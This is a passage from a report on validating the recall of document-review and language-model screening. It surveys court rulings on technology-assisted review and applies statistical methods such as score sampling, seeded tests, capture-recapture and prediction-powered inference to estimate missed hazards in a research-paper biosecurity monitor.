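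In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts would let a searching party use such software. He described decisions as "split" on how much that party had to reveal if the two sides had not agreed to be open with each other. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues quote both remarks in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (2026) and think courts may continue to disagree.

*City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018) was about the price of a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder. The parties agreed to search documents by keyword but disagreed about what should happen afterwards. Mallinckrodt, the drug maker, offered to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. The plaintiffs wanted Mallinckrodt to read a random sample of the null set (the documents that the search terms didn't match) and hand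 over anything relevant. The sample would be large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence.

Judge Iain Johnston sided with the plaintiffs in *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018). He called the number of missed documents a "known unknown" that sampling could reveal. Sampling was already a normal part of software-assisted review, and he saw no reason to treat keyword searches differently. Mallinckrodt objected only to the cost and gave no evidence of it. Johnston also noted that the potential damages were huge and that Mallinckrodt had substantial resources and most of the relevant information.

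He did not say how many relevant documents in the sample would be too many. If the plaintiffs wanted further searches after seeing the results, he would consider proportionality again and might make them share the cost. Even if a sample of the required size, about 2,400 documents, contained no relevant ones, a null set of two million could still contain up to about 2,500.

### Rejecting the elusion test on its own

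In the litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the two sides disagreed about nearly every step of Uber's document review. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California settled many of these disputes in *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024). It let Uber apply search terms before using the ranking software, provided that the parties first discussed the terms. It also adopted the plaintiffs' more precise rule, which was to pause and test the results after at least two consecutive batches of the highest-ranked unread documents, totalling 1,000 or more documents, contained no more than 10% relevant ones.

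Uber offered to disclose its recall and prevalence. The court also required it to disclose the numbers used to calculate them, which would let the plaintiffs see how reliable the estimates were. If a party finds 8 of the 10 relevant documents in a sample, its estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. If it finds 400 of 500, the interval around the same estimate is only about 76% to 83%.

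The plaintiffs also wanted to relabel the validation sample themselves, without seeing Uber's labels, and to discuss remedies if recall fell below 80%. Uber replied that this would give them too much say in its search and that no conceivable method was likely to reach 80%. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, the court declined to set a percentage. ACEDS reports that the court also rejected Uber's plan to validate with only an elusion sample, and required separate samples of accepted, rejected and unread documents, as in the chicken case.

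eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a similar dispute in the Insulin Pricing litigation. Express Scripts, a company that manages prescription drug benefits, wanted the validation sample to exclude documents that had gone through its quality control. Judge Rukhsanah Singh was reluctant to impose the plaintiffs' method, but found that the company's plan could produce "opaque and potentially unreliable" recall figures. She ordered the company to sample all the documents under review, using the chicken protocol.

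The plaintiffs asked for a recall target of 70% to 80% or higher. Express Scripts agreed to aim for at least 70% but not to be bound by that target, and Singh accepted this. She also declined, for the time being, to make the company reveal which group each validation document came from. Without that information, the plaintiffs would struggle to tell whether the software or the human reviewers had missed more of the relevant documents.

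These rulings rely heavily on one expert. Grossman wrote the chicken protocol, advised Uber in the passenger litigation, and supplied an opinion on how to train the software, which Singh cited.

### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

In *Schulte*, LinkedIn Premium subscribers allege that the company monopolised its market and overcharged them. In May 2026, LinkedIn disclosed 25 search strings and said it would use aiR for Review, Relativity's language-model product, to examine the documents that matched. After the plaintiffs asked for details, LinkedIn added that aiR would make the final decisions on relevance and that people would check samples from each category. The search strings left 204,444 documents for aiR to review.

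The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the keyword stage and make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of 19 selected employees. They also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the model. Judge Laurel Beeler denied all of these requests. Accounts of the case give different dates because she signed the order on June 30 and the court docketed it on July 1, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

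Beeler said the plaintiffs' concern about the keywords might have been warranted if they had shown that the 25 strings were too narrow, but they had objected only to filtering in general. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so reviewing everything would have been expensive. She still ordered the parties to discuss the strings and let the plaintiffs return to court if they could not agree on changes.

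Beeler refused the error estimates for two reasons, which eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes at length. First, the existing discovery order required LinkedIn only to say that it was using technology-assisted review, and it had done so. Second, the request was "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched rather than into the facts of the case. Courts generally allow this only when the requesting party can point to a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review, which she did not think was enough.

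DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls Beeler's order the first federal decision to accept a language model's final decisions on relevance. Peck, who now works at DLA Piper, co-wrote the analysis. It acknowledges that neither the plaintiffs nor Beeler questioned that use of the model, so she never had to decide whether aiR was accurate enough. Her order does not bind other courts.

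### *FTC v. Uber* and an agreed alternative

On July 2, Judge Thomas Hixson of the same court ruled in a separate case, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had brought against Uber. Uber had handed over about 18,000 documents from employees' files and said it was a quarter of the way through. The FTC calculated a total of about 72,000, which it called "shockingly low". Uber said that figure left out messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and that the total would be closer to 156,000.

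The FTC wanted Uber to raise its recall target from 75% to 85%. Judge Hixson refused because the deadline for handing over the documents was 11 days away. But he ordered Uber to produce a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant in the initial training set, except for any protected by legal privilege.

Uber's reviewers had marked about 10% of documents as relevant. Uber said the rate was low because its search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were defining relevance too narrowly. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) quotes Hixson's response: "There is no real way to answer that question without data." Uber also argued that the labels were work product, a lawyer's preparation for a case, which the other side normally cannot see. Hixson replied that, by that reasoning, the documents marked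 relevant would also be secret, and no party would ever have to hand anything over.

A sample of 300 rejected documents can settle a dispute like this. Suppose Uber's reviewers labelled 1,000 training documents, marked 100 as relevant, all correctly, and rejected the other 900. If the FTC agreed with all 300 sampled rejections, then by the rule of three, at most about nine of the 900 rejections would be wrong, and the reviewers' recall would be at least about 92%. If the FTC convinced the judge that 30 of the 300 were relevant, the reviewers would have missed about 90 relevant documents, and their recall would be about 53%.

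The two rulings can be reconciled. Beeler was applying an agreed discovery order that required little disclosure, and the plaintiffs had not explained what was wrong with the search. In the other case, the FTC had identified a particular dispute about labels that a small sample could help resolve. Hixson ordered the sample to find out whether the labels were wrong, without requiring the FTC to prove it first.

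Parties can also agree to disclose far more than Beeler would compel. On July 7, a third judge of the court approved such an agreement in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, described in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). A party that uses AI to judge relevance must disclose the model, its version and all prompts, and report any later change to a prompt within three business days. It must also sample the documents the AI rejected. The expected elusion rate, meaning the share of rejected documents that are relevant, is no more than 3%. This limit is loose, since a party that rejected 200,000 documents could meet it while missing 6,000 relevant ones.

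In an antitrust case against the health-payments company Zelis and several insurers, the two sides could not agree on how to validate the search terms and the software's results, so in July 2026 they asked a Massachusetts judge to decide, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2026).

| Case | What the party must measure | What the other side receives | Numerical target |
|---|---|---|---|
| *City of Rockford* (2018) | A random sample of the null set | Relevant documents found in the sample | None |
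| Uber passenger litigation (2024) | Samples of accepted, rejected and unread documents | Recall, prevalence and the numbers behind them | None |
| Insulin Pricing (2025) | Samples of accepted, rejected and unread documents | Relevant documents from the samples, but not their groups | At least 70% recall, not binding |
| *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026) | Nothing beyond LinkedIn's own checks | A description of the process, without error estimates | None |
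| *FTC v. Uber* (2026) | No new test of the finished search | 300 training documents marked irrelevant | Recall target stays at 75% |
| *James v. Cerebras* (2026, by agreement) | A random sample of the documents the AI rejected | Prompts, model details and validation results | Elusion expected to be at most 3% |

### Whether an audit should require a known defect

Toal and colleagues defend the rule that Beeler applied. They argue that the searching party is usually best placed to decide how to search its own data, and that courts should not second-guess a sound process just because an opponent dislikes it. If suspicion alone justified an audit, almost any large case could lead to a second dispute about the search, with lawyers defending their sampling and prompts instead of arguing over the facts.

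Audits can have other drawbacks. Prompts may reveal what a lawyer considers important, and Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat them as confidential work product. Johnston noted in *City of Rockford* that a sample of irrelevant documents could give an opponent material for a new lawsuit, although Mallinckrodt had not raised this concern. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that companies using AI still have to pay to collect and store the data, and that they adopt AI to reduce their costs, not to expand the search.

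The argument for the requesting party is that it cannot see how well the search worked. ComplexDiscovery notes that only the searching party has the data needed to measure elusion, yet the requesting party must identify a specific gap before it can ask for the result. A good search and a bad one can produce equally convincing sets of documents. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were satisfied with a recall of about 20%, even though they had far more information about the search than an opponent would.

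A requesting party can also find some gaps by looking for emails whose attachments are missing, or by comparing what it received with public records and third-party documents. ACEDS expects AI to make such checks affordable for small legal teams. But these checks only reveal missing documents that left a trace elsewhere. In *Deal Genius*, O2COOL knew which names to search for, but Deal Genius still had to run the search.

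Cost is a much stronger objection to some requests than to others. Running aiR on several terabytes of files would have been a large job. But LinkedIn's staff were already checking samples from each category, so if they drew those samples at random, an elusion estimate would have taken little extra work. An elusion figure alone could have misled the plaintiffs, but LinkedIn could also have reported the underlying counts, as the court required in the Uber passenger litigation. Requiring a party to point to a specific deficiency makes sense for expensive new searches and access to confidential files, but it is harder to justify for a few numbers that the searching party already has.

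Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes from *Schulte* and *Cerebras* that a party that wants error rates should negotiate for them at the start of the case. This works only if the other side agrees or a judge imposes the terms.

### Errors of interpretation

Disclosing recall and precision in full would not satisfy every critic. *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, by Cameron, discusses a staged 2026 hearing in which Peck, playing the judge, accepted language-model review based on these statistics. Cameron objects that they measure retrieval, not interpretation, so they don't test whether the model's summaries are faithful or whether it gave good reasons for withholding a document as privileged. He adds that the same prompt can produce materially different results an hour later.

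In *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter instead regards a language model as another tool for the same process, in which lawyers define the task, apply the software and validate the results.

Arnold & Porter has the better argument when the model is only sorting documents. Deciding whether a document is relevant requires interpretation, and comparing the model's decisions with an expert's blind labels tests how well it interprets them. Cameron's objection is more convincing when people rely on what the model writes. aiR also writes a rationale for each decision and an argument against it, and recall and precision don't measure whether these are accurate.

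A research monitor could easily make this kind of mistake. Suppose a language model flags a paper about an AI tool that can redesign toxins, but summarises it as a study of vaccine safety, and an analyst who reads only the summary dismisses it. The paper still counts towards the model's recall because the model flagged it. End-to-end recall would count the paper as missed, provided that a second expert read the paper itself. But if the analyst sent out an alert describing the wrong danger, even end-to-end recall would count it as a success. The operator would have to compare a sample of summaries and alerts with the original papers to find such errors.

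### What carries over to research monitoring

In a lawsuit, the opponent has a motive to object to a poor search, and a judge can order a better one. A research monitor has no such opponent or judge unless somebody appoints them. Requiring an auditor to first show a specific deficiency would therefore work badly. Nobody has the job of looking for gaps, so although an outside scientist might happen to notice a missed paper, the first clear sign of a gap could be an attack.

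Johnston observed that litigants sometimes prefer not to know what they missed, because a bad answer could hurt their case and cost them more money. A monitor's operator might likewise avoid measuring recall because it worries about losing its funding if it reports a poor result. Requiring regular error estimates from the start would be safer than waiting for somebody to find a defect.

Most of the papers a monitor rejects are already public, so an auditor could read a sample of them without exposing private files. But publishing the monitor's prompts and flagging threshold, rather than showing them only to a trusted auditor, could teach authors how to avoid detection.

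These numerical targets would not transfer well to monitoring AI research. A recall of 70%, which Singh accepted as a reasonable aim, would mean missing 15 of the 50 hazards in the invented year. Neither the 3% elusion limit in *Cerebras* nor the 2% benchmark mentioned in *Deal Genius* would be much use.

Hixson's sample would be more useful, though mainly for checking how analysts apply the definition of a hazard. If an auditor drew 300 of the papers that analysts dismissed in the invented year, the sample would probably contain none of the nine real hazards. But if the analysts had misunderstood the definition and dismissed every paper on protein-design software, and such papers made up 5% of the dismissals, the sample would contain about 15 of them. That would be enough for the auditor to notice the pattern and have the analysts reconsider the whole category.

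## How can misses be estimated when hazards are very rare?

To guarantee 90% recall with a plain random sample, the operator in the invented year would have to read about 195,000 of the papers the monitor did not flag. Four other designs need far less reading. The operator can concentrate on papers that scored just below the flagging threshold, plant known hazards in the stream, compare the monitor's finds with those of a second search, or have another language model label every paper and use experts to correct its labels. Each design reduces the reading by relying on an assumption about the undiscovered hazards, which the operator can rarely check in full.

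### Sampling by score

If the language model's scores are any good, missed hazards will be more common among papers that scored just below the threshold than among those that scored near zero. The evaluator can therefore divide the null set into bands by score and have experts read a larger share of the higher bands. If a band contains *N* papers and the experts find *x* hazards among the *n* they read, the estimate for that band is

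misses = *N* × *x* / *n*

and the total is the sum over all the bands. Because each band is scaled up by its own sampling rate, the total is right on average even if the scores are poor.

Suppose the operator scores the whole null set, including the papers that the keyword filter removed. About 10,000 papers score just below the threshold and contain four of the five missed hazards. The other 485,000 score lower and contain the fifth. If the experts can read 5,000 papers, a simple random sample would contain 0.05 hazards on average, while a sample of 2,000 papers from the higher-scoring group and 3,000 from the lower-scoring group would contain 0.8. Sampling the groups separately reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) from about 22 to about 13. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the one low-scoring hazard. If all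 five had scored just below the threshold, the standard error would be about 4.5.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, also reports a gain from sampling by score band. In its simulation of a classifier with a true recall of 95%, sampling 60 items from each of ten bands, instead of sampling at random, reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

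Evaluators can also give every item its own chance of selection, a method known as importance sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses it to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, and the estimate divides each result by that chance. Over a year of daily use, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

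Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with violations at 0.5%, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score. An item with a very small chance of selection represents very many others, so the estimate jumps when one is selected. The best weights lie between ignoring the scores and relying on them too heavily, but for one common accuracy measure, *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that the formula for them requires the figure the evaluator is trying to estimate.

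Score-based sampling does little to raise the recall that can be guaranteed. If a sample of 3,000 from the 485,000 low-scoring papers contains no misses, the rule of three still allows for about 485 misses among them, so guaranteed recall is only 45 / (45 + 485), or about 8%. A random sample of 5,000 from the whole null set, also with no misses, would guarantee about 13%. The score-based sample does worse because it uses 2,000 readings on a small part of the null set, when all the misses could be in the other part.

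If the operator could assume that low-scoring papers were at most a hundredth as likely to be hazardous as those just below the threshold, the same clean sample of 5,000 would guarantee a much higher recall, about 67%. But the operator would need evidence for that ratio, and a clean sample provides none.

A test on credit-card fraud shows how this trust can be misplaced. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods that use a model's predictions to choose which transactions to label. Of the 142,404 transactions in the test, 223 were fraudulent, or about 0.16%, which is 16 times the prevalence of hazards in the invented year. With about 3,560 labels (2.5% of the transactions), the methods' 95% confidence intervals contained the true fraud rate in only 63% to 82% of runs, compared with 92% for uniform random sampling.

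Wu and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the rarity of fraud, and that frauds the model confidently rated as harmless made the problem worse. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%. If a sample happens to include none of these, the estimate is too low, and the sample also shows too little variation, so the interval is too narrow. This happened even though all three methods spread half of the selection chance evenly over the transactions. A research monitor's worst misses are probably similar, because a dangerous paper that reads like routine vaccine work will get a low score rather than a borderline one.

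### Seeded items

Rarity matters much less if the evaluator supplies the hazards. In a seeding test, someone who did not build the monitor places known hazardous papers among the year's real ones and counts how many the monitor catches. If its recall on such papers is *R*, it catches all *n* of them with probability *R*ⁿ. The lowest recall that is consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the value at which this probability equals 5%:

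*R* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Catching 59 out of 59 seeds therefore supports a claim of at least 95% recall, and catching 29 out of 29 supports at least 90%. The evaluator can allow for a few misses by using more seeds.

| Seeds missed | Seeds needed to support 90% recall | Seeds needed to support 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of seeds before the test, because adding more after each miss until the result reaches the target would make the stated confidence level wrong. Good monitors can also fail the test, since one that catches 99% of such papers has only a 55% chance of catching all 59.

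Fifty-nine seeds can replace 195,000 readings only if the seeds are as hard to catch as real hazards. Suppose 60% of real hazards resemble the seeds, and the monitor catches 95% of those. The other 40% describe new techniques in unfamiliar words, and the monitor catches 30% of them. Its true recall is then 69%, although the seeding test could support a claim of 95%.

Airports have long tested their screeners with fake threats. X-ray machines can insert pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice or feedback. Many countries require the system. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass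 a test before they return to work if they fall below a minimum hit rate. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the inserted threats.

To find out how realistic these images were, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, for example, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. Such flaws were more common in images where the weapon was easy to see anyway. If screeners caught every flawed image, their hit rate on the realistic ones would be about 82%, not 88%. (This is an illustration, since the study did not report separate hit rates.)

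The flaws affected 65% of images where the software put the threat in a tray of loose items, but only 8% of images where it put the threat in a bag. Seeds used to test a research monitor could be just as easy to recognise if the evaluator wrote them all with one language model, or stated the dangerous result in the abstract, which a cautious author might not do. A simple check would be to mix seeds with real papers and ask experts to pick out the seeds.

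Seeds can also change how people work. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people were more willing to decide that nothing was there. In the invented year, 45 of the 5,045 flagged papers are hazardous, or 0.9%. Adding 59 seeds would raise that to about 2%, which may make little difference, but hundreds of seeds in a single week could leave analysts unusually alert. The operator would then overestimate how well the analysts normally perform. Planting seeds at a steady rate all year avoids this problem and may help the analysts stay alert.

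The seeds also have to enter the monitor early enough. If the evaluator gives them straight to the language model, the test doesn't cover the keyword filter. If the evaluator adds them to the downloaded papers and lets them continue to the analysts, the test covers everything except collection. The operator must then remove the seeds before anybody alerts a government.

### Past papers as test items

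Real papers that experts later judged hazardous avoid some of the problems of invented ones. The evaluator keeps the list of these papers from the monitor's developers, then checks how many the monitor flags. The formula for seeds also applies here. If a monitor flagged all 13 biological tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red, the result would support a recall of at least 79% for tools like those.

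The main danger is that the language model's training data included the papers. In 2012, two research groups published experiments in which H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, after a long public argument over whether journals should print them. A model that flags these papers may be relying on training text about the argument, and no such text will exist for a new paper. The keyword filter can have the same problem if its builders took their terms from famous cases.

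One way to check whether a paper was in a model's training data is to ask the model about it. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) studies models that forecast events which have already happened. Its prompt tells the model to say whether it remembers the event and, if so, to give details that it could know only from memory, such as a final score. An evaluator could similarly show the model only an abstract and ask for the paper's authors, journal or later reception. A correct answer is good evidence that the paper was in the training data, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a model may be influenced by a text it cannot recall in detail.

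Testing only on papers published after the model's training data ends is safer, but experts will have judged few of them. A test built from past papers also contains none of the hazards that everyone overlooked, because the papers were chosen after somebody noticed the danger.

### Two independent searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture and recapture, works for hazards if two searches cover the same papers. If the monitor finds *A* hazards, the second search finds *B*, and *m* of them are the same, then

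total hazards = *A* × *B* / *m*  and  the monitor's recall = *m* / *B*

Suppose a less effective monitor found 40 hazards in the invented year. Biosecurity specialists who didn't know its results found 30, and the monitor had also found 24 of these. The monitor's recall is therefore about 24 / 30, or 80%, and the estimated total is 40 / 0.8, or 50 hazards.

| | Monitor found it | Monitor missed it |
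|---|---|---|
| Specialists found it | 24 | 6 |
| Specialists missed it | 16 | 4 (estimated) |

This method doesn't require sampling the null set, but with only 30 papers in the second search, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, about 61% to 92%. For small numbers, epidemiologists usually prefer Chapman's version of the formula, (*A* + 1)(*B* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1, which also gives a total of about 50 here. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's version to estimate how many infections go unreported.

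Jacquinet, Denis and colleagues (2015), in *Legionnaires' disease*, used the method on a problem of almost the same size. Doctors in the Belgian region of Wallonia had reported 29 cases to the authorities in 2012. Hospital laboratories had records of 40, and 26 cases were on both lists. The estimated total was 45, so the reporting system had caught 65% of cases. The confidence interval for the total ran from 41 to 48, but the two lists together already contained 43 different cases. Because the interval includes totals that are impossibly low, it suggests that the usual approximations are failing at these numbers.

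The formula assumes that the two searches miss papers independently. If they share blind spots, it overestimates the monitor's recall. Suppose there were another 30 hazards that neither the monitor nor the specialists could recognise. The table's three observed counts and the 80% estimate would stay the same, but the monitor would have found only 40 of 80 hazards, or 50%.

The overlap between two searches can overstate their recall even if the searches share no information and each could find any of the hazards. Suppose 25 of the 50 hazards are plainly worded and 25 are obscure, and each search finds 90% of the plain ones and 30% of the obscure ones. Each search then finds 30 hazards on average, and about 22.5 of these are found by both. Estimated recall is 75% (22.5/30), but true recall is 60% (30/50), because both searches are more likely to find the plainly worded hazards.

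Jacquinet and colleagues acknowledge that their sources may have been linked, because the microbiologists who supplied the hospital list also had a duty to report cases. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, warns that nobody can test directly whether two sources are independent. A third source helps, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three.

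Adding the third source can change the estimate a lot. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* estimated the number of breast cancer cases in one population from three lists. The estimated total was 766, 814 or 958, depending on which two lists the researchers paired. Using the third list, the researchers found that the pair behind the highest figure was not independent, and combining those two lists gave about 803. However, comparing three lists cannot reveal a type of case that all three systematically miss.

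*Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* used this method to estimate how many relevant studies literature searches had missed. Epoch AI could have tried something similar with the three sources it searched, but its report does not give the number of papers found in more than one source. Even with that number, the estimate of missed papers would probably be too low, because the searches used keywords for the same categories of model and a paper with unusual wording could easily escape all of them.

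A better second search would use different information from the monitor. For example, specialists might hear about a worrying result from colleagues or at a conference rather than through a keyword search. An independent expert should also check every hazard on the second list, especially those the monitor missed. If the six missed papers in the table turned out to be harmless, the monitor's estimated recall would rise from 80% to 100%.

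### A second language model, corrected by experts

Suppose a second language model labels every paper in the null set. Its labels contain errors, so experts read a random sample and measure how far it is off. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimator for yes-or-no labels. Written as a count of misses, it is

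misses = *K* − *N* × (*a* − *b*) / *n*

Here *K* is the number of papers that the second model classifies as hazardous, out of *N* in the null set. The experts read *n* papers chosen at random, of which *a* are the model's false alarms and *b* are hazards it missed. The estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the model is, as long as the experts' labels are correct and the sample is random.

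When targets are common and the model is accurate, this can save experts a lot of time, but it works badly in the invented year. Suppose the second model flags 1,000 of the 494,955 papers as hazardous, of which four are real hazards, and does not flag the fifth. A random sample of 2,400 papers will typically contain about five of the 996 false alarms and no hazards. Five false alarms in the sample scale up to about 1,031 among all the papers, so the estimate is 1,000 − 1,031, or −31 misses. With four false alarms in the sample, the estimate would be 175.

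The model-assisted estimate is unstable because its error depends on how often the experts and the model disagree, whereas the error of a plain elusion estimate depends on how many hazards there are. Here the model is wrong about 997 papers and there are only five hazards, so the standard error is about 14 times as large as it would be without the model.

An improved version, called PPI++, multiplies the model's labels by a number λ so that evaluators can give a poor model less weight. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no labels, the best choice of λ makes the estimate as precise as possible, given enough data. In this example, the best value is about 0.004, because four in 1,000 of the model's positives are real. But evaluators have to estimate λ from the experts' sample, which has a 98% chance of containing no hazards. If it contains none, the estimated λ is zero, so the model's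 labels have no effect and the result is the same as in an ordinary elusion test.

This is why the method needs some hazards that experts have labelled. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to recall, which can't be calculated without labelled hazards because the calculation would divide by zero. The extended method lets experts read more of the papers that are likely to be hazardous, provided that the evaluator knows each paper's chance of selection and no paper's chance is zero.

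In the invented year, the simplest use of this freedom is for experts to read all 1,000 papers that the second model called hazardous. At 20 an hour, this would take 50 hours and turn up four of the five misses, if the experts recognised them. The operator would then know that the monitor's recall was at most 45 / 49, or 92%. Even if the experts found no hazards in a sample of 2,400 papers that neither model flagged, there could still be about 617 more misses, so the second model barely improves the guarantee.

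It may also find fewer than this example assumes. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a language model's judgements with human labels on 5,000 decisions about whether a chatbot's response was harmful. The model missed 76 of the 146 that people had labelled harmful, or 52%. In 63 of those 76, the harmful content was framed as educational or explanatory. Nearly every scientific paper is framed that way, so a model with this weakness would be a poor choice for the job.

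An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, uses the model's error rates instead of its errors in the sample. If the model calls a share *q* of the papers hazardous, recognises a share *r* of real hazards, and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless papers, the true share is

(*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Dobi and colleagues use this formula when false alarms become too common to ignore. In the invented year's null set, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 495 false alarms alongside five real hazards, so the operator would need to know *f* almost exactly. If experts found ten false alarms among 10,000 harmless papers, the null set could contain from about 240 to 910 false alarms, a range too wide to detect five hazards. Chen and colleagues also prove that this correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference whenever the model makes mistakes.

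Skipping the correction is worse. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examined tests of medical software that treat a language model's labels as the truth. When 10% of patients were ill, a labeller that correctly identified 90% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones could make the software's estimated recall wrong by up to 37 percentage points.

Most recent tests of these methods involve targets that are far more common than hazards. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combined three language models with human checks to estimate how many news headlines were misinformation. Its method needed 616 human labels to get an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best rival method needed 742. But 55% of the headlines were misinformation, and an interval that wide would be useless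 for estimating a rate of 0.001%. The lowest rate that Chen and colleagues simulated was 10%.

Confidence intervals can be unreliable when the labelled sample is very small, even if hazards are not rare. In *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the intervals from one variant contained the true value in only 81% to 87% of trials when experts had labelled 20 items. An evaluator with 20 labelled hazards could have the same problem when estimating recall, no matter how many harmless papers the experts had also read. The evaluator could obtain those hazards by seeding them or running a second search, but would then know the second model's recall only for kinds of hazard that somebody had already thought of or found.

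## Does a guarantee still hold when monitoring never stops?

A recall guarantee covers the papers and the version of the monitor that the evaluator tested. It is too optimistic if the operator repeated the test until the monitor passed, and it can stop holding when the model is updated, the prompt is edited or a new kind of hazard appears. A yearly recall figure also does not measure speed, since a hazard found eight months late counts as much as one found the next day.

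### Testing until a test passes

Suppose a legal team wants to find half of the relevant documents in a collection. Before the review starts, experts set aside a random sample of ten relevant documents. The team then reads the collection in the order the software suggests and stops once it has found five of the ten. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) prove in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that a team following this rule will, on average, stop too early.

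Their proof uses a collection in which all *N* documents are relevant, so that recall is simply the share the team has read. The ten sampled documents fall at random places in the reading order and divide it into 11 stretches, which have the same average length. The fifth sampled document comes at the end of the fifth stretch, so the team stops on average after 5/11 of the collection, or about 45%. For a goal of 50% and a sample of *n* documents (*n* being even), the formula is

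expected recall = ½ × *n* / (*n* + 1) × (*N* + 1) / *N*

The last factor is almost exactly 1 in a large collection. The average shortfall shrinks quickly as the sample grows, and with 100 sampled documents, expected recall is 49.5%. With ten sampled documents, recall falls below 50% in about 62% of reviews.

The bias arises because the team checks the sample repeatedly and stops the first time the result is good enough. By chance, the result is better than the true value at some checks and worse at others, and the team is more likely to stop when it is better.

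Repeated elusion tests have the same flaw. Lawyers often sample the unread documents, resume the review if the sample contains anything relevant, and later draw a new sample. If 1% of the unread documents are relevant, a single sample of 300 has a 5% chance of being clean, meaning it contains no relevant documents. If the extra work between tests finds little, the chance that at least one of ten samples is clean is about 40%. A team that reported only the last sample would appear to have passed a strict test.

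### Two valid stopping rules

Lewis and colleagues propose two rules that avoid this bias. Under both, the team sets a number before the review starts, and the review ends when that many of the sampled documents have turned up.

The quantile rule estimates the point in the reading order by which the team will have found a share *t* of the relevant documents. With *r* sampled documents, the estimate lies at position (*r* − 1)*t* + 1 among them. For ten documents and a goal of 50%, that is position 5.5, so the team has to continue to the sixth. The rule requires at most one more sampled document than the naive rule. It corrects the average, but recall would still fall below 50% in about 38% of reviews like the one in the proof.

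The binomial rule gives a guarantee at a chosen confidence level. The team stops at the *j*th sampled document, where *j* is the smallest number that satisfies

P(*X* ≤ *j* − 1) ≥ 95%

and *X* is the number of successes in *r* independent trials that each succeed with probability *t*. If the team had found less than a share *t* of all the relevant documents, it would have had at most a 5% chance of coming across *j* or more of the sampled ones. For 80% recall at 95% confidence, the requirements are:

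| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the team must find before it stops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

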